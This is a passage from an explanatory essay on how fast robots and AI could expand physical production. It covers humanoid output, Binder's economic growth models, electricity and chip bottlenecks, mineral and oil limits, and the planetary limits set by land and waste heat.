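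Many of the autonomous machines already in profitable use are not shaped like humans. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of self-driving trucks to remote mines. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a mobile base, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain conclude that the human shape is rarely the best for industrial work.

Humanoid robots could work in factories and homes that people can't quickly rebuild, and they could also do jobs that come up too rarely to justify a specialized machine. Repair is the clearest example of such a job, because a broken machine can't be redesigned to suit the robot repairing it.

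### How many robots there are and what they cost

Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms that repeat a programmed motion.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
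| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China. Those domestic sales alone were about a third of the world total, so China's full share of production must be higher. The International Federation of Robotics expects worldwide installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, so the industry itself does not forecast explosive growth.

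In 2025, manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production was far smaller but growing much faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids that year and that output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière treat this pace as an anomaly because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

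Unitree, a Chinese company, is the largest maker of humanoid robots. Another Chinese company, UBTECH, shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. American companies have fallen well short of their plans. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla intended to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. By July 2026, Tesla was still installing its first production lines and had not disclosed any verified robots from them, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

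Prices for humanoid robots vary about tenfold. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500, the American company 1X charges $20,000 for its household robot Neo, and Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. Siemens gave a target of cutting the cost of factory humanoids from €250,000 to €30,000. That target is close to the price Binder assumes, but robots at that price would replace workers only if they could do the work.

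### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money were unlimited. They expect output to have reached about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. They assumed that people would run the factories, without superintelligent AI directing them or robots helping to build more robots.

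One of their estimates comes from past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. Applying this range to robots gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Past surges are only a loose guide, because the factor was nearly 5 for American synthetic rubber and only 1.2 for the small drones used in Ukraine.

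They also worked out which parts would run short. The world makes billions of cameras and batteries a year, but far fewer precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if every one went into humanoids. Robots with elaborate hands could need three times as many or more.

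Factories also take time to build. A new one takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, though Western firms could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes that Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon could make 6,000 robots a year in the space where it now makes 150 to 500.

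Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Reaching the plausible range would require doubling output every six to eight months for three years. But billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would at first replace only a small share of these workers.

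For now, lack of ability seems to limit humanoids more than the supply of gears does. The world's reducer (gearbox) output could support about 30 times as many humanoids as manufacturers made in 2025, and most of the robots they made couldn't do much useful work. Evidence Engineering argues that motors, gearboxes and magnets already limit humanoids more than AI does, and individual production lines may well be waiting for parts. Gear supply would quickly become the bigger limit if the robots became good at their jobs.

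### What would show that manual labour is becoming replaceable

Sales figures are currently weak evidence that humanoids can do physical work, because many buyers want them for research and publicity. Test scores can also mislead. Astra briefly led the robot benchmark RoboDojo because it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles, even though it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots points out that a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

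A better measure is how long robots work for paying customers before a person has to step in. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and that in commercial use its robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months. Similar results for wiring, welding repairs or pipe fitting would be much stronger evidence than another laboratory demonstration. Another useful measure is how long a robot takes to learn a new job at a site it has never seen, since an economy where robots need six months to learn each skill would be very different from one where they need a few days.

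Cost per finished job matters as much as success. In the bottle experiment, AI processing cost $12.72 per attempt even with the improved software. At four minutes an attempt, that is about $190 an hour, excluding the cost of the arms, compared with the $30 an hour that Binder uses for human labour.

The most direct evidence would come from the industries an explosion depends on, such as mining and construction. If the hours of human work per tonne of ore or per finished building halved within a few years, including the hours of the technicians and remote operators who support the robots, it would be hard to deny that machines were replacing manual labour. Repair work would be especially important to track, because a factory that still needs people to fix its robots can't yet copy itself without them.

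## How long the first doubling would take

Binder's estimate of yearly doubling applies to an economy that already makes the things needed for such rapid growth, which today's rich economies mostly don't. To match that economy, the United States would have to raise machinery's share of its output more than 15-fold. If total output doubled over the same period, the country would then be making about 31 times as much machinery as it does today.

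The first doubling would take longer than later ones because it couldn't be achieved by reassigning what already exists. Restaurants and shopping centres, for example, can't make transformers or generate power. Electricity companies need turbines before they can expand, turbine makers need castings and machine tools, and the machine tool industry is small and would have to grow first.

### A robot sector inside the old economy

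In the second part of the series, Binder starts with a simple model. Investors use some of the existing economy's output to set up a separate sector that has no human workers and reinvests everything it makes. Let K be this sector's capital and g its maximum growth rate. Let Y be the yearly output of the old economy and s the share of it that investors divert. Then

dK/dt = gK + sY

The first term is the sector's own reinvestment, and the second is what it receives from outside. If the sector starts from nothing and the old economy stays the same size, the solution is

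K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes c units of capital, that happens when K reaches cY, at

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gc/s)

Binder sets c at 3, roughly the ratio of capital to yearly output in the United States. About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as the most investors could divert. The table gives the years to the first doubling.

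| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Reducing investment lengthens the wait less than one might expect. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the diverted share of GDP from 13% to 0.1% extends it from 4.5 years to 12.5, because the sector only has to double a few more times. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, which a few large companies could afford. Low investment would therefore delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent one.

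The early years would look unremarkable. With 13% diverted and g at 0.6, the new sector adds 6% to total output after one year, 17% after two and 36% after three. Total output doubles after four and a half years and doubles again less than two years later.

Two of the inputs are questionable, but the errors offset each other. Investors could not take the whole 13%, since most of it replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and the old economy would shrink without it. Taking half would lengthen the first doubling to 5.6 years. But a value of 3 for c is too high for a sector that builds no houses or shops. If the sector grows at 0.6 by reinvesting everything, each unit of its capital yields 0.6 units of output a year, so c is about 1.7. With both changes, the first doubling takes 4.7 years.

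### Why electricity sets the pace

Binder's fuller model follows 71 American industries instead of treating output as a single product. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new capital. The model holds consumption and net exports at today's levels.

Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start so small that even a modest shift of investment is large for them. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a big industry and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. This is a much stricter test than counting robots. In the model, the number of robots grows from almost zero to more than 20 million in about four years,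 while electricity might double once.

| How hard the equipment works | First doubling of utilities | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Emergency level | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

These times assume that new capital starts producing immediately. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. At today's level of operation, making robots and computing free would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months.

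Running equipment closer to full capacity shortens the first doubling by almost two years. American utilities run at about 73% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would give 37% more output without new power stations. Grids can't use all of that, because they keep some plants idle for hot afternoons and breakdowns. Robots could do more of their work at night, when there is spare power, but a first doubling in 2.4 years still looks like the optimistic end of the range.

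Binder also let the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment, worth about $50 trillion, and reuse the parts. This saved a few months at most, even assuming an unrealistically large share of the parts could be recovered. Most of that capital is either in use or is housing, which doesn't help build factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars made a negligible difference. Binder puts durable goods at less than 2% of consumption. That seems low, since official accounts put them at about a tenth of consumer spending, measured at retail prices and including imports, so postponing these purchases could help somewhat more than the model suggests.

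### Time under construction

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a factory or machine and its first output. The lag equation from Binder's growth estimate is g = a × e^(−gL), where a is the economy's growth rate with no lag, L is the lag in years, and g is the growth rate with the lag. In the 71-industry model, a is 0.71 at the emergency level. With no lag, the economy doubles in just under 12 months once it has the right mix. A half-year lag lengthens this to about 15 months, and a one-year lag to about 18.

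The same half-year lag adds about 20 months to the first doubling, because the model starts with nothing under construction. No new capital comes into use for the first six months. After that, a power station may have to wait for a turbine factory that is itself waiting for machine tools, so the lag delays growth several times over.

The next table combines lags with saving, the share of output invested. Each cell gives the years to the first doubling of utilities, then the extra years to the second, all at the emergency level.

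| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the planner can use | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

The case with 50% saving and a half-year lag is close to the one Binder presents to general readers, in which electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machinery can't absorb the money any faster. If people kept consuming the same share of output as today, the first doubling would take nearly six years even without lags.

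Binder finds that the time to the first doubling rises roughly linearly with the lag. The average lag is about half the construction time, so projects that take four years to build would have an average lag of about two years. If this trend continued, a two-year lag would put the first doubling almost nine years away.

### The conversion of American industry after 1940

The United States has shifted its industry to new products on this scale once before, during World War II. American carmakers built about 3.8 million cars in 1941, stopped civilian production in February 1942 and converted their plants to make tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines. Military aircraft output rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Machine tool shipments rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942, then fell once the new factories had their equipment.

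Industry as a whole grew much more slowly, taking about four years from 1939 to double its output. Steel production rose by only a third between 1940 and 1944. Electric utilities generated about 60% more power over the same four years, mostly by using their plants more heavily, since generating capacity grew by only about a quarter. In Binder's model, too, machinery grows quickly, electricity lags behind, and much of the early gain comes from running existing plants for more hours.

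The war economy started with a lot of slack. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, counting people on government relief work, and steel mills had run at about two-thirds of capacity the year before. An economy at full employment doesn't have these reserves, but robots could work in factories that now stand empty at night and at weekends. The wartime government also did many of the things that Binder's planner does. It paid for new plants, decided who got scarce metals and stopped households from buying cars. Unlike a robot economy, though, wartime industry had to find and train millions of new workers.

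Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long a new factory could take, even in wartime. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 and finished its first bombers there in the second half of 1942. It did not reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944, as learning to make the aircraft took much longer than putting up the building.

### Fast factories and the AI build-out

Tesla's Shanghai plant followed a similar pattern, but faster. The 168 days Binder cites cover construction. The first cars reached buyers at the end of 2019, about a year after the groundbreaking, and the plant delivered about 480,000 cars in 2021. Tesla already had a finished design and could buy parts from the world's largest car industry. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, but it started with a disused appliance factory in Memphis and brought in mobile gas turbines because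 the grid connection wasn't ready.

A single project can hire the best crews and get parts ahead of other buyers, which an entire economy can't do. The current rush to build AI data centres is a better test, because many well-funded companies are trying to build at once. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and projects a further 75% rise in 2026.

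The potential capacity of 93 purpose-built AI data centres rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, according to IEA estimates in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is a doubling every seven months. Actual electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew more slowly, by 50% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that data centres of all kinds have a capacity of about 120 gigawatts and that the IEA expects another 120 by the end of the decade. Their total capacity would therefore double in about four years. World electricity demand would take about 19 years to double at the 3.6–3.8% annual growth forecast in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*.

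AI data centres, like solar panels and smartphones before them, have grown quickly by drawing on a much larger economy, and their suppliers are already struggling to keep up. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA reported delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, and expected the shortages to last for years. The IEA also expects the shortage of memory used with AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and reports that gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

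A data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Large transformers now arrive 24 to 48 months after they are ordered, up from 6 to 12. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next decade, compared with 5,000 in the last. This would roughly double the world's capacity in ten years, which is less than half as fast as the doubling in Binder's model.

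But these waiting times overstate the lag in the equation. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes about three months to make, so most of a three-year wait is time in the queue. More transformer factories would shorten the queue, and a planner who knew demand would keep doubling would build them early. A manufacturer who suspects the AI boom will end has good reason to keep the queue rather than expand. Much of the delay on power lines also comes from permits and planning, which robots would not speed up.

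Builders can avoid the grid by generating power on site, as xAI did. But the IEA estimates that a site relying on its own gas plants needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Only about a fifth of these American projects had started clearing land or building.

On this evidence, an average lag of half a year is plausible for factories but too short for power systems as countries build them now. Because the doubling is measured in electricity, a first doubling in four years would require much faster grid construction as well as robots.

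### Whether advanced chips would be the narrowest bottleneck

A factory for the most advanced chips costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. An engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States argues in *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI would do little to change this. Even if AI did all computer-based work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the engineer estimates that advanced chip capacity would grow by only 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%.

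Much of the argument concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tonnes and takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up. ASML's suppliers, which make the optics and other specialized parts, would have to expand too.

Staff at a new chip factory also have to learn to make working chips. A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but engineers would still have to make real wafers to find them. This has typically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. Robots would add little, in the engineer's view, because these factories are already automated except for maintenance and repairs.

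The engineer calls the 20–30% increase in growth a guess. Even if it is right, growth of 18% a year doubles capacity in just over four years, about as long as Binder's model takes to double electricity. The two sides disagree mainly about the second and later doublings, which Binder expects to come much faster.

The supply of EUV machines, which are needed to make advanced chips, could well be a bottleneck. ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach 100 a year by 2030, when there would be about 700 in all, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Doubling that stock in a year would take 700 more machines, seven times the expected output.

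However, ASML can expand faster when customers pay for it. It plans to raise production capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML triple its output within two years, which would take growth of about 75% a year. The planned expansion is much slower than that, but it is driven by ordinary demand, without AGI. Robots might also help more than the engineer assumes. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that chip factories take longer to build in the United States and Europe because few construction workers there have experience building them.

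The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Binder's central estimate, a server that draws about 12 kilowatts replaces 130 people. Replacing all of America's roughly 160 million workers would then take about 1.2 million servers and 15 gigawatts, slightly less power than the 93 AI sites already have. Patel's figures imply that 700 EUV machines could support about 200 gigawatts of AI chips, enough for an American economy 13 times its present size. That allows between three and four doublings, which fits one reader's suggestion, in response to Binder's series, that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

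If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate Binder uses, the first step alone would need 1,500 gigawatts, and a shortage of chips would delay everything. The robots would also have to compete for chips with AI research and every other use of AI. Another reader pointed out that manufacturers could much more easily expand production of older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV machines. These chips use more power for the same work, but they would let a robot economy avoid the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain.

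### Where the model is too fast or too slow

Binder's model assumes a planner who knows from the first day that the economy will grow many times over and invests accordingly. Real investors would take time to believe this. The model also starts with robots and AI that can already do every job in every industry, and with fully experienced construction crews. Robots would be slower on their first building sites. Binder acknowledges that both effects would add time.

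Grouping the economy into 71 industries also hides shortages of individual products, such as the shortage of large transformers that is delaying the AI build-out. The coarser tables give slightly lower growth rates than the 398-industry version, but that small difference doesn't account for these shortages.

Some of Binder's other assumptions make the model's economy grow too slowly. It begins as the American economy of 2017 with no projects under way, while the real economy would have power stations and chip factories half built when AGI arrived. The AI boom has already moved investment towards the industries that matter most. The model also allows no extra imports, though an American robot boom could buy machine tools from Germany, Japan or China. Such imports would help one country more than the world, since the exporters would have fewer machines of their own. Every industry in the model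 also keeps its 2017 methods, even when robots make it worthwhile to change them.

People would also respond in ways the model leaves out. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might work in manufacturing during the boom than before it. Houses and cars would also cost more for several years, until robots made them cheap, and voters might well object.

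The starting date is uncertain. Binder counts from the day when machines can do all the work, but they would probably gain that ability one industry at a time. If robots took over warehouses and car plants several years before they could build power lines, the economy could do much of its reorganizing before full automation. The first doubling after full automation might then take only two or three years, because most of the delay would have come before Binder starts counting.

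## Whether energy and minerals would run short

Once production can double, resources determine how many times. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth, though oil is the main exception. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would also have to build new power systems quickly enough to keep growing, and much later it would have trouble getting rid of waste heat.

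### Oil, gas and coal

The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels of oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the amount still recoverable at 1.5 trillion. It estimates that about a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's roads, factories and machines. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of them, and building those would take all the remaining oil.

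The essay's appendix gives a lower limit, about twice today's economy, because cars, ships and chemical plants would also use oil during the expansion. It allows a total of 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels for the first doubling. At that rate, the oil would last until the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

There may be much more oil than this. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an International Energy Agency figure of 6.2 trillion barrels, which would allow a seven- to tenfold expansion. That figure covers oil that companies could extract with known methods, even if unprofitable at today's prices. A reader of Binder's series said that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas commercially. Binder, who had written that a tenfold expansion was impossible under any assumptions about oil, replied that this applied only to today's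 production methods and that there were plenty of substitutes.

Growth would slow well before oil ran out if extracting it took more equipment. If equipment runs at the emergency level (day and night, with pauses for maintenance) and owners reinvest everything, the economy's maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year, a doubling time of 10 or 11 months. If oil and gas fields needed five times as much equipment for each barrel, the rate would fall to 0.58 and the doubling time would rise to 14 months. With ten times as much equipment, the doubling time would be 20 months.

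Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, since people have used only about 16% of it. Coal would last much longer, since mines have produced about 400 billion tonnes and more than 9 trillion remain.

Warming from carbon dioxide emissions is a more serious problem than supply. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. If output doubled every year and the mix of fuels stayed the same, growing the economy to ten times its present size would release about 500 billion tonnes, or 13 years' worth at the present rate. Each further year at that size would release 380 billion tonnes and add about 0.17°C of warming.

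Nothing physical would stop a government from accepting this damage, so climate would limit growth only if people chose to avoid the damage. An economy running on solar power and batteries would grow more slowly. At the 2030 costs Binder uses, its maximum growth rate would be 0.45 per year instead of 0.79. After three years at these rates, an economy that burned fossil fuels would be 2.8 times as large as a solar-powered one that started at the same size. A country could also burn gas for the first doubling or two and then switch to solar power.

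### Copper and the scarcer metals

Copper is the common metal most likely to run short. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When the copper content halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs about twice as much equipment. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, and doubling the economy would take roughly as much again.

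The next table gives Binder's estimates of how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew, compared with today.

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The last figure for copper looks optimistic. Expanding the copper stock tenfold would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, but Binder cites estimates that the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes. If the economy needed as much copper per unit of growth as it did in the past, the ore would run out when the economy was seven or eight times its present size.

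Extracting copper from ordinary rock would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains of ore, and its atoms have to be freed from inside common minerals. In *Earth resources*, Skinner (1979) warned that silver, tin, lead and zinc would eventually have to come from such rock.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for most industrial uses.

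Growth would hardly slow if ore became harder to mine. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.75. The speed of mining could be a bigger problem. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so doubling the stock in two years would take 17 times today's output. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. AI might shorten the exploration, permitting and financing that take up much of that time, but manufacturers might still have to switch to aluminium long before the copper ran out.

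Dysprosium helps the strong magnets in robot motors withstand heat. It occurs with other rare earth metals, so getting enough would mean mining 50 to 100 times as much of the others. Motors can work without rare earths, but ordinary ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare earth magnets.

### Iron, aluminium and gold

Geology hardly limits the supply of iron or aluminium. The richest iron ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest that companies mine, so using poorer ore can't raise costs very much. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and if the best ore ran out, producers could extract aluminium from clay or coal ash. But smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper with aluminium makes the economy depend more on its power supply.

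Binder's estimates for individual metals leave out gold and silver, which a reader of the series thought was a serious gap. The reader calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Gold is important in electronics because it conducts well and doesn't corrode.

Extracting gold from common rock would plausibly take a lot of energy. Average rock contains about 4 milligrams of gold per tonne, so producing this year's output of roughly 3,500 tonnes would mean processing almost 900 billion tonnes of rock. In *Producing metals from common rock*, Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues modelled this process and note that the energy needed tends to infinity as the concentration falls to zero.

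But an industrial explosion would not need today's output of gold. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, and electronics uses only about 300 tonnes a year. People hold more than 200,000 tonnes above ground. If electronics doubled its use every year, that stock would last almost nine years, provided its owners sold it. Silver is a harder case because industry uses more than half of the supply, and much of the silver it uses is difficult to recover. Copper can replace silver in many electrical contacts, including those in solar cells, though silver conducts better and corrodes less.

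### How fast an electric economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also models economies that run entirely on electricity from one source. It assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate at the emergency level, based on US government cost projections for each technology. The rate with fossil fuels is 0.79.

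| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Binder's texts give different doubling times for a solar economy because their assumptions about storage and costs differ. Without storage, the economy doubles in 11 to 14 months. With four hours of batteries, it doubles in 18 months at 2030 costs and 22 months at 2023 costs. The August 2026 essay uses today's costs, so it puts the doubling time closer to two years than one.

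Part 4 of the series gives a growth rate of 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months, for an economy that runs on present-day solar farms and has already removed offices, vehicle cabs and other things that serve only human workers. With fossil fuels, this economy could grow at 1.15 a year before construction delays, compared with 0.79 for the economy in the table. Most of this advantage disappears with solar power, because removing offices does little to make solar farms easier to build.

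Switching to solar power would slow growth more than Binder's main estimate assumes. That estimate lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year to account for costlier mining and fuel. Solar power with batteries at 2030 costs would lower it to 0.45, and adding Binder's construction delays would lower it to about 0.40, so output would double every 21 months instead of 14. If people also consumed as much as in Binder's example, output would double about every three and a half years.

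Even 0.45 may be too high. A reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed. At the emergency level, factories run through the night, so they would need at least 12 hours of storage or another source of power. Wind and nuclear plants could provide some of that power, and a mixed grid would probably do better than solar alone.

### Energy payback time

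An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the stock of panels would grow by a tenth of its size per day and double in about seven days (0.69 × 10). An economy that relied on these panels could not keep growing faster than this, because it would run short of energy to build new ones.

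Today's energy systems typically take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In Binder's electrified economy, solar power takes 1.6 years, counting the energy that suppliers use, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows more slowly, at 0.48 a year, because it also has to build everything else. By comparison, machine tool makers need about a month to produce enough to replace their own equipment.

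If energy were free in the fossil-fuel version of this economy, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and the doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Ordinary solar panels are heavy because they must last about 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build many more. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last one year and use as little material as possible.

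The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil. Machines would roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, would capture different colours of sunlight. In a sunny place, each square metre would generate about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Making a square metre would take about 4 megajoules, which the film would generate in a little over a day.

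Including converters, iron-air batteries (which store energy by turning rust into iron) and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raises the solar panels' energy payback time to about 10 days. The electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system. Payback would take about four days if the panels were next to the factories and four weeks with 3,000 kilometres of power lines.

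This calculation still leaves out the factories that make the parts. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 16 days to put as much energy into its metal as it took to build the cell. As with Shulman's robot factories, fast growth leaves less output to spread that cost over, so each panel has to carry a larger share of it. With time in days, the growth rate g solves

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

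The payback time is 10.4 days without factories, and factories add 154g days, where g is the daily growth rate. Solving for g gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials, install equipment and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days, assuming everything is made in one place. Binder finds that even with 12 days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, output would still double within about a month.

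This is much faster than today's solar industry, and several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody has deployed tandem perovskite cells at large scale, and a thin film on open ground would have to survive a year of wind, hail and dust. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder used Claude to help design the system and to estimate the factories' size and construction time, which came to two to three weeks for most factories.

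Even if the design is somewhat too optimistic, solar power could still double several times a year, provided the cells and batteries worked. If every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai plant did, the doubling time in Binder's equation would rise to about a month. Binder also gets about a month by assuming the factories have as much equipment as today's, but without the delays.

Materials and waste could still be problems. At 100 terawatts, compared with today's average world energy use of about 20, the system would need more caesium and iodine than today's known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine, and other cell designs might avoid caesium. The system would also cover 2.5 million square kilometres and wear out at least 250 million tonnes of film a year, more than half the weight of the plastic the world now makes annually.

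An economy with such panels might take longer than two weeks to double. Binder thinks that mining and smelting could probably keep up, but that vehicles, robots and chips might take longer because they need more complicated supply chains. Even nanotechnology would need heavy batteries to store power overnight or heavy cables to send it long distances.

### Land, sunlight and waste heat

Growth on Earth has a limit even if every technology works. Nachtrieb and Smith put present energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching the planet at about 5.5 million exajoules. That is about 8,600 times as much, so energy use could double 13 times before reaching it. But nobody could capture all that sunlight, because panels waste most of it and people, crops and forests need some of the land. Covering all land with Binder's film would generate about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times today's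 energy use, which allows only eight doublings.

Heat could stop growth sooner. Nearly all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, which the planet must radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when heat from sources such as nuclear fusion would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. As *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, people could not survive anything close to that temperature. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) gives more useful thresholds of 7°C and 12°C of warming. The 1°C row in the table below is scaled down from that paper's result.

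| Limit | Average power (terawatts) | Multiple of today's use | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1°C | 1,700 | 85 | 6.4 |
| Solar film covers all land | 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 7°C | 12,000 | 600 | 9.2 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12°C | 22,000 | 1,100 | 10.1 |
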